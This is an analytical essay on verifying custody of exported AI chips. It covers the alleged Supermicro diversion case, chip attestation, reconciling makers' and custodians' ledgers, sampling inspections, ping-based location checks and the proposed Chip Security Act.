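*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) gives the prosecutors' account, in which Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers as if for the company's own use. Supermicro assembled many of these servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. To get the orders past Supermicro's compliance staff, the defendants and Company-1 produced false records naming Company-1 as the final user.

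The $2.5 billion of orders ran through 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

Supermicro audited Company-1 in August 2025, visiting sites where the company claimed to store the servers it had bought. The real servers were already gone. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators had replaced them with thousands of "dummy" servers, physical replicas that did not work, and later used some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection at a rented warehouse. According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, the indictment accuses Sun of helping to stage the replicas in December 2025 and of making false statements to the department's officer.

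Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. His sentencing is due in September 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and will stand trial in March 2027. The trial was due in November 2026 but was postponed after Liaw's lawyer revealed a grand jury subpoena to the company, according to Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*. The case against Liaw and Chang remains unproven, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* states that readers should treat every fact in the indictment as an allegation.

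Reviewing the paperwork had not exposed the alleged scheme either. In 2024, after Supermicro's auditor resigned, a board member examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone knew of a diversion. Gerut (2026) points out in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that the alleged scheme was already under way by then. A second internal inquiry ended in August 2026 and found no evidence that current senior managers had known about it.

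Export rules apply to the chips themselves, but an inspector who checks the serial numbers on box labels against an invoice hasn't confirmed which chips are inside. Customs officers can check a barrel marked "whisky" by testing a sample. The nearest equivalent for an AI chip is to set it a task that only the genuine device can perform.

### How attestation works

Attestation is a chip's reply to a challenge, digitally signed with a private key built into the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one, so a valid signature shows that a genuine device answered.

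The process starts in the factory, where Nvidia fuses a unique secret key into each of its data-centre chips, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of those chips. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia device.

To check the chip later, a verifier sends it a random number, called a nonce, which the chip must include in the message it signs. The nonce prevents a cheat from recording a good reply and replaying it. *TNIC* (2025), a design for secure network cards, also combines a factory key with a nonce.

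An Nvidia chip signs its reply with a second key instead of using the factory key directly. It makes this key by combining the fused secret with measurements of its firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip. The reply contains 64 records, which include digital fingerprints of the firmware and settings. The verifier can compare them with the values Nvidia publishes for that firmware version.

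Before relying on the reply, the verifier has to confirm that the signing key belongs to a real Nvidia chip. It follows a chain of five certificates from the signing key to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root, since a dishonest operator could supply a false one. It also asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the possible results as valid, expired, invalid or revoked. The service's answers have a nonce too, so nobody can pass off an old clean result as current.

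If every check succeeds, the verifier knows that a genuine chip with a particular identity has just replied. The verifier must then find that identity in the custodian's records. Otherwise, a custodian that had lost a bonded chip could present another genuine chip, perhaps a borrowed one. BIS or an independent inspector would also need to choose the nonce, because a custodian that chose its own could prepare the replies in advance and then sell the chips.

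Much of this is already in commercial use. Nvidia offers a free service called Fleet Intelligence, which keeps an inventory of a customer's chips and can check them by attestation every day or on demand. The customer installs a small program on each server, and Nvidia's servers verify the signed evidence. But the service offers attestation only for Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Two of the three restricted models mentioned in the Supermicro indictment, the H100 and H200, belong to the older Hopper generation. The H100 has the necessary key, so Nvidia could probably close this gap by changing the service.

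Fleet Intelligence is also optional, and it reports to the chips' owner. Under a bond, such checks would have to be compulsory, and the results would have to go to someone other than the owner. Other chipmakers would need an equivalent. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) found that chips from AMD and Intel, as well as Nvidia, already had many of the necessary security features, and that Google was remotely checking the chips in its own data centres for tampering.

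### What a valid reply leaves open

None of the replicas in Company-1's warehouse could have passed attestation, but real servers in sealed boxes would also have failed, because a chip needs power and a working computer around it to sign anything. A missing attestation from a warehouse is therefore weak evidence of theft. The custodian would have to unpack and start the machines the inspector picked, with the number depending on the sampling plan. This is practical for ordinary servers but much harder for the newest rack-sized systems, which need liquid cooling, so a bond might allow those only a short time in storage.

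Attestation also does not show where a chip is. A chip in Shenzhen with a network connection can sign just as one in Johor can. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) lists this among the limits of Nvidia's system, along with the need to trust the maker's keys. BIS would also need visits or signal timing to establish location.

A smuggler may also pass an inspection with real chips. In an earlier case that CNAS describes, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors. The chips then went to China. If the inspectors had used attestation during their visit, all 2,400 chips would have passed. Repeated checks would have given BIS a better chance of detecting the diversion, since the chips would have had to go offline for the journey and a custodian would have had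 to explain why.

If someone extracted a chip's secret key, another device could reply in its place, and CNAS warns that commercial security features generally do not withstand well-resourced attackers with physical access. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that hardware for enforcing AI rules should be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves signs, but need not be tamper-proof. This lower standard suits a bond because a custodian whose chip stopped replying correctly would have to account for it anyway.

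### Chips, boards and servers

Technicians regularly replace parts of an AI server. In a typical Nvidia machine with eight processors, each chip is fixed to its own small board, the small boards plug into a larger one, and a metal case holds everything. When a chip fails, a technician usually replaces the small board. The serial number on the case stays the same, even though one of the server's eight controlled chips has changed.

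A bond that tracked only servers would miss a custodian who removed the chips one board at a time and left the right number of cases in the right racks. Tracking only chips would cause problems for freight companies and guards, who handle boxes and cannot read a key inside a processor. Boards need tracking too, because technicians send them away for repair, and a repair centre may move a working chip from a damaged board to a sound one.

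The record therefore needs to link all three levels by listing the boards in each server, the chip on each board and its certificate, and the date of every change. The server maker would create the original list during assembly, and the custodian would update it after each repair. If 5 percent of chips failed each year, a site with 10,000 chips would replace 500 annually, enough to hide the steady diversion of a small number of chips if nobody recorded the replacements.

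Other components can help confirm that a server is intact. Nvidia's recent network cards and switches also support attestation, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, and Nvidia installs a signing key in its switch trays at the factory. If all eight processors and the network cards in a server match its assembly list, the server probably hasn't been tampered with. If a processor responds but the parts around it aren't on the list, either a technician has forgotten to record a repair or someone has moved the chip.

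### What chip makers would supply

Chip makers would have four main duties under a bond, and the basic one is to keep a ledger of every unit shipped. Each entry would give the chip's identity, its board number, the buyer and the date of shipment. A maker must already handle every chip individually to give it a key and a certificate, so the extra work would mostly be connecting factory records to sales records. A server maker that buys chips, such as Supermicro, would add the number of the server each chip went into.

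The maker would also have to supply the means of checking signatures, including the root certificate, the list of revoked certificates and the correct measurements for each firmware version. BIS would need these for as long as a chip stayed in custody, even if the maker had stopped selling that model. It would be sensible for BIS to hold its own copies, because Nvidia has a commercial interest in sales to the same custodians and its services might be offline during an inspection.

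The maker would also have to record who returned each faulty chip, what happened to it and which unit replaced it. Fewer returns make this easier, and some of Nvidia's Hopper chips have a way to repair faulty memory channels that avoids unnecessary returns. If a faulty chip arrived from a company that had never signed for it, the maker would know that a transfer had gone unrecorded.

The most contentious duty would be to refuse support for units that a custodian or BIS had reported missing. The maker would decline repairs, replacements and technical help, and could mark the chip's certificate as revoked. Mobile networks similarly block handsets reported stolen, but the effect on a smuggled chip would be weaker. A blocked phone loses its network, while a chip with a revoked certificate can still train models, and its Chinese owner never expected a warranty. Refusing support would mainly protect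 honest buyers of second-hand chips, who could check before paying, and so leave thieves fewer places to sell.

Nvidia might object even to this. When it announced its monitoring service in December 2025, it stressed that its chips have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The four duties require none of these. The chip signs only when someone challenges it, and the maker withholds services without accessing the hardware.

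### Comparing the ledgers

The maker records the chips it shipped and those that came back, and the custodian records the chips that arrived, those that left and those still there. Chips can go missing between the two even when each ledger is complete and internally consistent.

Suppose a maker delivers 1,000 chips to a custodian and sends 30 replacements over the following year. The custodian reports that it has returned all 30 faulty chips, but the maker has received only 22.

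| | Maker's ledger | Custodian's ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Original chips delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Replacements delivered | 30 | 30 |
| Faulty chips returned | 22 | 30 |
| Chips that should be in custody | 1,008 | 1,000 |

An inspector who visits the data centre finds 1,000 chips, and every one passes attestation. The custodian's books balance, and the maker sees eight late returns, which is not unusual. Only comparing the custodian's records with the maker's shows that eight chips left the data centre as faulty and never reached the repair centre. At $34,000 each, the price implied by Epoch's valuation of the Megaspeed hardware, they would be worth $272,000.

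Nuclear inspectors check for the same discrepancy when uranium moves between sites, and call it a shipper-receiver difference. The cause is often innocent. A lorry may still be on the road, a clerk may have mistyped a number, or the custodian may have destroyed a failed part, which it would have to prove separately. Because the ledgers list each chip's identity as well as the totals, the custodian would know which eight chips it had to account for. It would remain liable for each one until the repair centre signed for it.

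Comparing ledgers alone would not have exposed the alleged Supermicro scheme, because Supermicro's records showed servers going to Company-1 and Company-1 claimed to have them. Attestation would have helped because the machines on display were fakes. But it would have been useless for the eight chips in the example, which the custodian no longer claimed to hold. A bond therefore needs attestation to catch chips that are recorded but missing, and ledger comparison to catch chips that are no longer in the custodian's records.

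### Who would keep the registry

Someone has to hold the ledgers and compare them. In the proposal closest to a bond, which the AI research group Convergence Analysis examined in 2024, BIS would run a chip registry. Makers would register each high-end chip they produced, and holders would report every transfer. The group thought the makers' part would be easy to enforce. Nvidia and AMD then had more than 95 percent of the market, so BIS would need the cooperation of only two or three companies.

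Transfers are harder, because many are between two foreign companies. Convergence Analysis found no American precedent for making such companies report to the US government. BIS would have to expand its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US export controls to certain foreign goods made with American technology, and threaten to cut off anyone who refused. The group expected allies to object that this was overreach. A bond would partly avoid the problem, because a foreign custodian would have agreed to report as a condition of its licence.

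Convergence Analysis left hardware checks out of its likely design because it judged them hard to build and probably possible to bypass. It still expected a global registry to reduce smuggling almost at once. A registry would probably catch careless smugglers and those who could not name a plausible buyer. However, Company-1 could have registered its servers correctly on arrival and not reported that they had left, and without attestation BIS would have had a registry entry matching each replica in the warehouse.

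Two other proposals would put registration under an international agreement, for a different purpose. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want governments to be able to halt the training of dangerously powerful AI models. They would combine a global registry with a documented chain of custody for chips, identity checks on buyers and checks on where chips are after sale. Scher and colleagues (2025), as summarised in Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), would require registration and monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

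A registry meant to limit training has to cover American data centres as well as foreign ones. A bond would stop tracking a chip after domestic release, so it could not replace either scheme. The threshold in the Scher plan would also suit a bond poorly. Two ordinary servers contain 16 H100s, and a smuggler could keep hundreds of chips off the register by spreading them over enough small sites. Rahman makes the related criticism that a developer could link many small clusters to train a large model. A bond avoids this problem by recording individual chips from the factory onwards, however few are in one place.

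BIS is the natural owner of a registry for bonded chips, because it grants the licences and would make the claims. A separate clearing house, funded by custodians' fees, could compare the ledgers daily and pass unexplained gaps to BIS and the surety. Chip makers should not run the clearing house alone, because a maker that found a gap would have to report one of its own customers, perhaps just before a large order.

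### Trade secrets, cost and old chips

Companies have good reasons to keep their chips out of a government database. Nvidia's ledger is in effect its customer list, and competitors could learn from a custodian's ledger how quickly it was expanding. A central file giving the location of every large cluster would also be a tempting target for spies.

The clearing house could do much of its work without seeing this information in readable form. Each party could convert its chip identities into codes by the same secret method, submit only the codes, and reveal details only where the codes disagreed. BIS could hold addresses separately for inspectors. Attestation discloses little about a customer's work, since it covers the chip's identity, firmware and settings. Nvidia's monitoring service also collects data on power, temperature and use, but proving a chip's identity would not require that data.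 BIS would still learn how many chips each custodian held, and some companies will object to that however well BIS protects the data.

Storing the records would cost little compared with the chips, and the main expense would be staff. If a registry held 10 million chips and one entry in a thousand failed to match, staff would have 10,000 discrepancies to investigate. Convergence Analysis described BIS as severely underfunded in 2024 and noted that a president can order the agency to create a registry but generally cannot give it more money without Congress. Charging custodians would help, particularly if they paid more when their own mistakes caused the discrepancy. Even then, BIS would have to concentrate on large or repeated discrepancies, so a smuggler who diverted small numbers of chips at long intervals might go unnoticed.

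Older chips are the hardest to verify. Nvidia introduced its full attestation system for GPUs with the H100, so inspectors would have to identify earlier models such as the A100 mainly by serial number and physical examination. Rahman found that the A100 was often the best choice for a developer trying to train a large model on small, unregistered clusters, because it is cheap and plentiful and has a lot of memory for its speed. A registry that began with new chips would not cover that developer's hardware.

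BIS could accept a lower standard of proof for older chips that custodians declare. It could not expect to find every older chip, but an incomplete registry would still be useful for enforcing a bond, because a bond covers only the chips that a custodian has signed for. The registry will also become more complete as older chips wear out and newer ones make up more of the world's computing power, provided that custody of the newer ones begins when they leave the factory.

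## Counting chips and checking where they are

A custodian that has signed for its chips has to show from time to time that it still has them. The check starts with an equation that works for any stockroom:

opening balance + receipts − authorised removals = closing balance

If a physical count is lower than the closing balance, either chips have left without permission or someone has made a mistake in the records.

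Suppose a data centre starts the year with 94,400 bonded chips. During the year it receives 8,000 chips in new servers and 5,000 replacements for failed chips. It returns the 5,000 failed chips to the maker and, with approval, exports 2,400 old ones. The closing balance should be 94,400 + 13,000 − 7,400 = 100,000. If staff count only 99,992, the custodian has to explain what happened to the other eight chips, which is the number in one ordinary server.

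A correct total doesn't prove that the right chips are there. A custodian could sell a new B200, replace it with an old H100 and still count 100,000 chips. The equation therefore has to hold for each chip separately. A chip that has arrived and has no recorded exit should have a balance of one, and the H100 shouldn't be on the list.

### What customs makes a warehouse record

Customs law already requires bonded warehouses to keep this kind of account. Under section 19.12 of the customs regulations (eCFR), their records must show the beginning balance, receipts, withdrawals, adjustments, destructions and the balance on hand, by date and quantity. They must also show where the goods are within the warehouse, and CBP must be able to follow the goods from deposit to withdrawal. Most warehouses may keep these records by hand, which would be unworkable for 100,000 chips. Foreign-trade zones, a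 separate customs arrangement for storing and processing goods before duty is due, must record much the same balances, plus scrap and waste (eCFR). A chip custodian would also need to record scrap and waste, to account for dead boards.

For identical goods, a warehouse may use first-in, first-out accounting, which records the oldest stock as leaving first, whichever box actually leaves. A custodian might want to use this method for new H100s, which are interchangeable to a buyer, but it would conceal which chip had left. Customs law bars first-in, first-out accounting for "restricted merchandise", and a chip bond should bar it for controlled chips.

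The warehouse must count its stock at least once a year, either all at once or category by category. It has 45 days after its business year ends to prepare a reconciliation on CBP's Form 300, which it keeps for five years. According to Miller & Company's *BONDED WAREHOUSE PROPRIETORS (§19 CFR 19.12(g))*, a summary for warehouse operators, the form covers all opening and closing inventory and all receipts, manipulations and removals. The warehouse normally sends CBP only a letter certifying that the form exists, is accurate and is ready for review. For chips, the custodian would have to give BIS the reconciliation itself so that BIS could compare it with the maker's ledger.

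The customs rules on shortages would be too lax for a chip bond, which would need a reporting threshold of one chip. A warehouse must report any theft or suspected theft immediately and confirm it in writing within five business days. It must report other shortages that quickly only if they reach 1 percent of the value of a shipment or involve more than $100 in duty and tax. Smaller ones can wait for the annual reconciliation. In a shipment of 1,000 eight-chip servers, 1 percent is ten servers, worth about $2.7 million at the price implied by Epoch's Megaspeed valuation. The $100 test would not help abroad, because nobody owes US duty on a chip in Malaysia.

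### Why a chip count can be exact

That standard would be unreasonable for nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors also compare records with a physical inventory, but the two rarely match exactly at plants that process material in bulk. A reprocessing plant, for example, dissolves spent fuel in acid to extract plutonium. Some of the plutonium sticks to the pipes or leaves with the waste, and every measurement of the rest has a margin of error. Inspectors call the difference between the records and the measured stock "material unaccounted for", and a plant can have some even if nobody has stolen anything.

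If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium in a year and measures it to within 1 percent, its records could be wrong by 80 kilograms. That is ten times the 8 kilograms that the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb. In 2003, Japan disclosed that its Tokai plant was 206 kilograms short after 25 years of operation, then reduced the figure to 59 kilograms by revising its estimates.

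Chips come in whole numbers, and although clerks will still scan a board twice or forget a delivery in transit, each error involves a particular chip, so someone can trace and correct it. BIS could reasonably ask about a discrepancy of a single chip, whereas nuclear inspectors have to decide how large a discrepancy must be before it concerns them.

### How many servers to check

Remote attestation could check every running chip every day, but an inspector on site has less time and has to take a sample. Suppose the data centre with 100,000 chips keeps them in 12,500 servers, and 125 of the servers, or 1 percent, are missing. The inspector picks servers at random from the inventory and goes to look at each one.

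The chance that the first server is present is 12,375 in 12,500. If it is, the chance that the second is present is 12,374 in 12,499, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the probability that the inspector finds nothing wrong, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the probability of finding at least one gap. For N servers, of which m are missing, and n checks, the formula is:

P(at least one gap) = 1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

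C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The number of checks rises steeply as the loss gets smaller.

| Servers missing | Chips missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1,000 | 295 |
| 10 | 80 | 3,235 |
| 1 | 8 | 11,875 |

If each server takes ten minutes to check, two inspectors could check 295 in about three working days but would need about six months to check 11,875. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch a custodian who has sold $34 million worth of chips, but not one who has sold a single server.

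The number of checks needed also depends on how the smuggler takes the chips. If the 1,000 missing chips came from 1,000 different servers, checking 36 servers would be enough, provided the inspector tested all eight chips in each. A smuggler who knew this would take whole servers instead of single chips.

Servers spread across many small sites are harder to inspect. If the 12,500 servers were spread evenly over 100 buildings, the inspectors could still pick 295 from the combined list, but they would probably have to visit about 95 of the buildings. BIS might reasonably prefer large custodians for this reason alone.

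All these numbers assume that a check can tell a real server from a replica. If a check exposes a fake with probability d, the chance of finding at least one is roughly 1 − (1 − dm/N)^n. If d is one half, the number of checks needed to detect 125 missing servers doubles to about 590. If d is zero, the chance is zero for any number of checks. An inspector who looked only at cases and labels could examine all 12,500 servers and conclude that nothing was missing. Prosecutors say officials did this with a smaller number of Supermicro replicas. Each check therefore has to include attestation.

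### Visits without much warning

Customs law requires a warehouse to tell CBP when it will count its stock, so that officers can attend. The warehouse chooses the date, which does little harm when the concern is unpaid duty on goods such as furniture. But a chip custodian with a month's warning could bring chips back from an unauthorised site nearby before the count, and they would pass every test because they are the original chips.

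Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, similarly criticizes a bill in Congress that would allow "periodic" audits of exported chips. Rehman argues that visits must be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections, because a site could otherwise move incriminating items before the auditors arrive. Under the additional agreements that many states have signed with the nuclear agency, inspectors can generally demand access with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if already at the site.

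The inspector should also choose which servers to examine only after arriving. A custodian with several data centres could move the same machines from one to the next ahead of the inspectors, so BIS would need to compare the machines' identities across all the custodian's sites, preferably on the same day. Section 19.12 has a weaker version of this rule, which requires some warehouses that store one shipment in several places to reconcile the stock at all the locations with a single record.

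Short-notice inspections are harder to arrange abroad. An inspector may need a visa, an escort from the host government and a landlord who will open the cage, and anyone involved in these arrangements could warn the custodian.

### Timing a signal

Between visits, BIS could use ping-based location verification, which times signals between a chip and trusted servers to calculate the farthest the chip could be from them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a version explained by the researcher Erich Grunewald. A "landmark" server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies with its authenticated identity, and the server measures the delay.

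Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge, the signal has spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so a chip connected by fibre is within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. A smuggler might use radio links, which are faster than fibre, but nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The chip must therefore be within 1,500 kilometres, whatever equipment the smuggler uses.

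For a data centre in Johor and a landmark in nearby Singapore, either limit would be good enough to rule out China. Hainan island is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and the Chinese mainland is farther still, so a 10-millisecond reply would show that the chip was in neither place. The chip could still be in Jakarta rather than Johor.

#### Delay

Anything that slows the reply makes the chip look farther away than it is. Cables rarely run in straight lines, routers hold traffic in queues, and the chip takes time to sign. If signing added 30 milliseconds, the radius would grow by 3,000 kilometres, unless the verifier knew the minimum signing time and could safely subtract it. Because a custodian can add delay but cannot make a signal arrive early, the method should produce more false alarms than false reassurances. A verifier can reduce the false alarms by pinging each chip many times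 and using the fastest reply.

#### Relays

A smuggler could leave a small computer in Johor to answer the landmark and forward each challenge to the real chip in Shenzhen. This fails as long as the secret key stays in the chip, because the computer in Johor cannot sign and has to wait for the chip's reply. The extra distance of about 2,600 kilometres each way adds at least 26 milliseconds in fibre. If the smuggler extracted the key, however, the computer in Johor could sign immediately and the chip would appear never to have moved.

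The landmark has to be trustworthy too. A custodian that ran its own could make it report any delay it liked.

#### Borders

A chip can be close to a landmark and still be in a different country. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border and within 1,000 kilometres of Shenzhen. A landmark in Hanoi could rule out China only if the reply came back within about 1.4 milliseconds, which leaves almost no time for signing or for an indirect cable route. Landmarks in several cities would narrow the area, and one next to the data centre would cut the network delay most. Sites close to a border would still need more visits than those in Johor or the Gulf.

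Satellite positioning signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer points out. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), discusses using location data to focus investigations and find stolen or missing chips. IAPS judged delay-based methods the most promising. Developers have demonstrated them on Nvidia H100s, according to Dorsey's 2026 commentary for the Heritage Foundation, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*.

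Pings cannot reach a chip in a crate. American officials have secretly placed tracking devices in shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This works for a few suspicious shipments, but a bond would have to cover every chip in transit, and a legitimate custodian would know about any tracker that was a routine part of the scheme. The scheme would still have to rely mainly on signatures at each handover.

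### CSET's comparison of five methods

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, is the most systematic comparison of these checks. In the interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise said they had considered five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, the timing of pings, and "topology-based" methods, which estimate a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

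They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. A video inspection could show somebody else's servers, for example, and an inventory tool is reliable only if its operator is honest. The team recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the four criteria.

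The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips physical inspections and pings would each detect. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. This suggests that the ranking does not depend on a particular guess about prices or smuggling rates. However, the scenarios all come from the same model, so they are not independent evidence. The ranking is still plausible, because once the software and landmarks exist, another ping costs almost nothing, while another inspection may require a flight.

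Feldgoise also warned that ping-based verification has "serious limitations" and recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results. He didn't expect either method to stop smuggling, but he thought they would give BIS leads and force smugglers to spend money on evading them. He expected this to deter some smuggling but called the amount "unknowable".

Diverted chips found per dollar is a useful measure, but a bond also requires evidence good enough for BIS to claim money from a surety. An unanswered ping shows only that a chip failed to reply, which has many innocent causes, while an inspector can record that the custodian was given a chip's serial number and could not produce the chip. It makes sense to ping every connected chip routinely, send inspectors where replies are missing or odd, and make some visits at random so that a custodian with a stolen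 key cannot rely on clean ping results to avoid inspection.

Some critics doubt that tracking is worth doing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is infeasible at scale, and that a processor in Singapore could be serving either an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The first objection is weaker against occasional pings, which do not follow a chip continuously. The second is correct, because a ping covers only the chip's location. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats location, the user's identity and the purpose of the computing as separate things to verify.

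### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering whether to make location checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would have required advanced AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" before export, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. By February 2026 the bill had 9 sponsors in the Senate and 33 in the House, according to ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*. GeoComply sells location checks, so it stood to gain from the bill.

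The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version in March 2026. The passages Rehman quotes leave much to the Commerce Department. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic on-site audits, and an exporter would need only one. The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. It would apply "to the maximum extent practicable" and rely on techniques already feasible at enactment, which favours updates to existing chips over new hardware. Rehman thinks a year is far too long and notes that the original bill set shorter deadlines.

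Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists the main options as facility inspections, company attestations and pings. A company attestation is presumably a statement from the company, without a signature from the chip. If Commerce accepted such statements alone, the law would add little, because the front companies in smuggling cases have been willing to sign false paperwork.

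Supporters of the bill include AI safety groups as well as conservatives. The briefing *The Chip Security Act*, from CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, answers Nvidia's complaint about backdoors by quoting a clause stating that nothing in the bill requires a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A separate CAIS Action Fund briefing adds that on-site audits would allow for data centres with no outside network connection, which a ping could not reach.

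The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That fairly describes running timed checks on millions of chips, which nobody has done, but not on-site audits, which the committee's version also allowed.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor, later described Nvidia's view differently. He told MIT Technology Review in November that the company's representatives had responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", but had never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster supports the bill, but his account is consistent with what Nvidia sells. Newsroom America notes that the company's Fleet Intelligence software could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia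 confirmed this to Reuters, but would not discuss whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Locating a cooperative customer's chips is easier than locating those of a customer who is trying to hide them, so both Foster and the industry association could be right.

The bill's best chance of passing is as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always enacts. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later, House Republicans released the text of the defence bill. It includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), in the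 South Korean newspaper Busan Ilbo, lists the Chip Security Act among the defence bill's measures and reports that exported data-centre AI chips would need a security mechanism to verify whether anyone had diverted them. As of 9 December 2026, the House had yet to vote, and the defence bill still needed Senate approval and the president's signature.

If the bill becomes law, a chip bond would be considerably easier to introduce, because exporters would already have to provide some way of checking for diversion and Commerce would have decided which methods it trusted. The accounts of the bill do not mention a licensed custodian, a surety or a fixed payment for a missing chip, so BIS would learn about more losses without gaining a new way to collect money for them.

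### What cloud providers would have to supply

Cloud providers would do most of the daily work, because they run the machines. Each would have to add the rack and building to its record of chips, boards and servers, and update the record after every move. Large providers already track their hardware closely for maintenance and accounting, but they would have to add the receipts and exit documents that tie each chip to the bond, and send the daily balance to whoever compared the ledgers. A provider would also have to report a server's move between its own sites in advance, or the server's next ping might look like a diversion.

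To allow outside checks, providers would also have to run the attestation software on every server and let the landmark's messages through the firewall.

Some customers make this harder by renting whole machines and installing their own operating systems. The provider may then have no software of its own on the server and no right to interrupt a training run that has cost millions of dollars. The provider would need either a contract requiring the customer to answer challenges or a separate management processor in the server that could query the chips without going through the customer's system. A brief check between jobs would usually be enough, but a long training run might need one partway through.

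If 1 percent of a site's 100,000 chips were offline for repair or maintenance on a given day, 1,000 would not respond to checks, and a smuggler could pass off a stolen rack as part of that downtime. The provider would have to record a reason for every absence and keep the chip available for inspection. A bond might allow three days to explain why a chip is not responding and 30 days to get it working or show it to an inspector. These deadlines would not prevent theft, since a courier could take a server from Johor to Shenzhen well within three days, but BIS would know about it within weeks instead of at the annual count.

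A provider would need staff who could admit inspectors at any hour, find a server by its serial number and power up spares. A provider that rents space would have to get the landlord to agree to visits in advance. For air-gapped sites, which have no outside connection, the provider would have to pay for more frequent visits in place of pings.

At the end of the year, the provider would submit a reconciliation, signed by a senior officer, listing every chip in the opening balance, every arrival and exit, and every chip still in custody. Amazon could add all this to its existing systems. A new cloud company with 2,000 chips would need much of the same software and round-the-clock cover, but have far fewer chips to spread the cost over.

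## Controlling who uses chips while they are in custody

A cloud company could pass every count and inspection and still give full use of its chips to a customer who is barred from buying them. Customs can protect the tax on whisky in a bonded warehouse by controlling what leaves, because people drink the whisky only after it is removed. But an AI chip can be used while it remains in custody, even by someone in another country.

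Suppose a company headquartered in Shenzhen rents 10,000 bonded chips in Johor for 90 days. The data centre supplies 21.6 million chip-hours (10,000 × 24 × 90), and no chip moves. At the end, all 10,000 pass attestation and answer pings from Singapore on time, and the custodian's closing balance is correct. If the bond covered only physical custody, the rental would not breach it.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The customer in Johor had enough computing to do the same almost eight times, and could have sent the results home as files. The diffusion rule included a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but BIS removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote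 Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

### Chinese customers in foreign data centres

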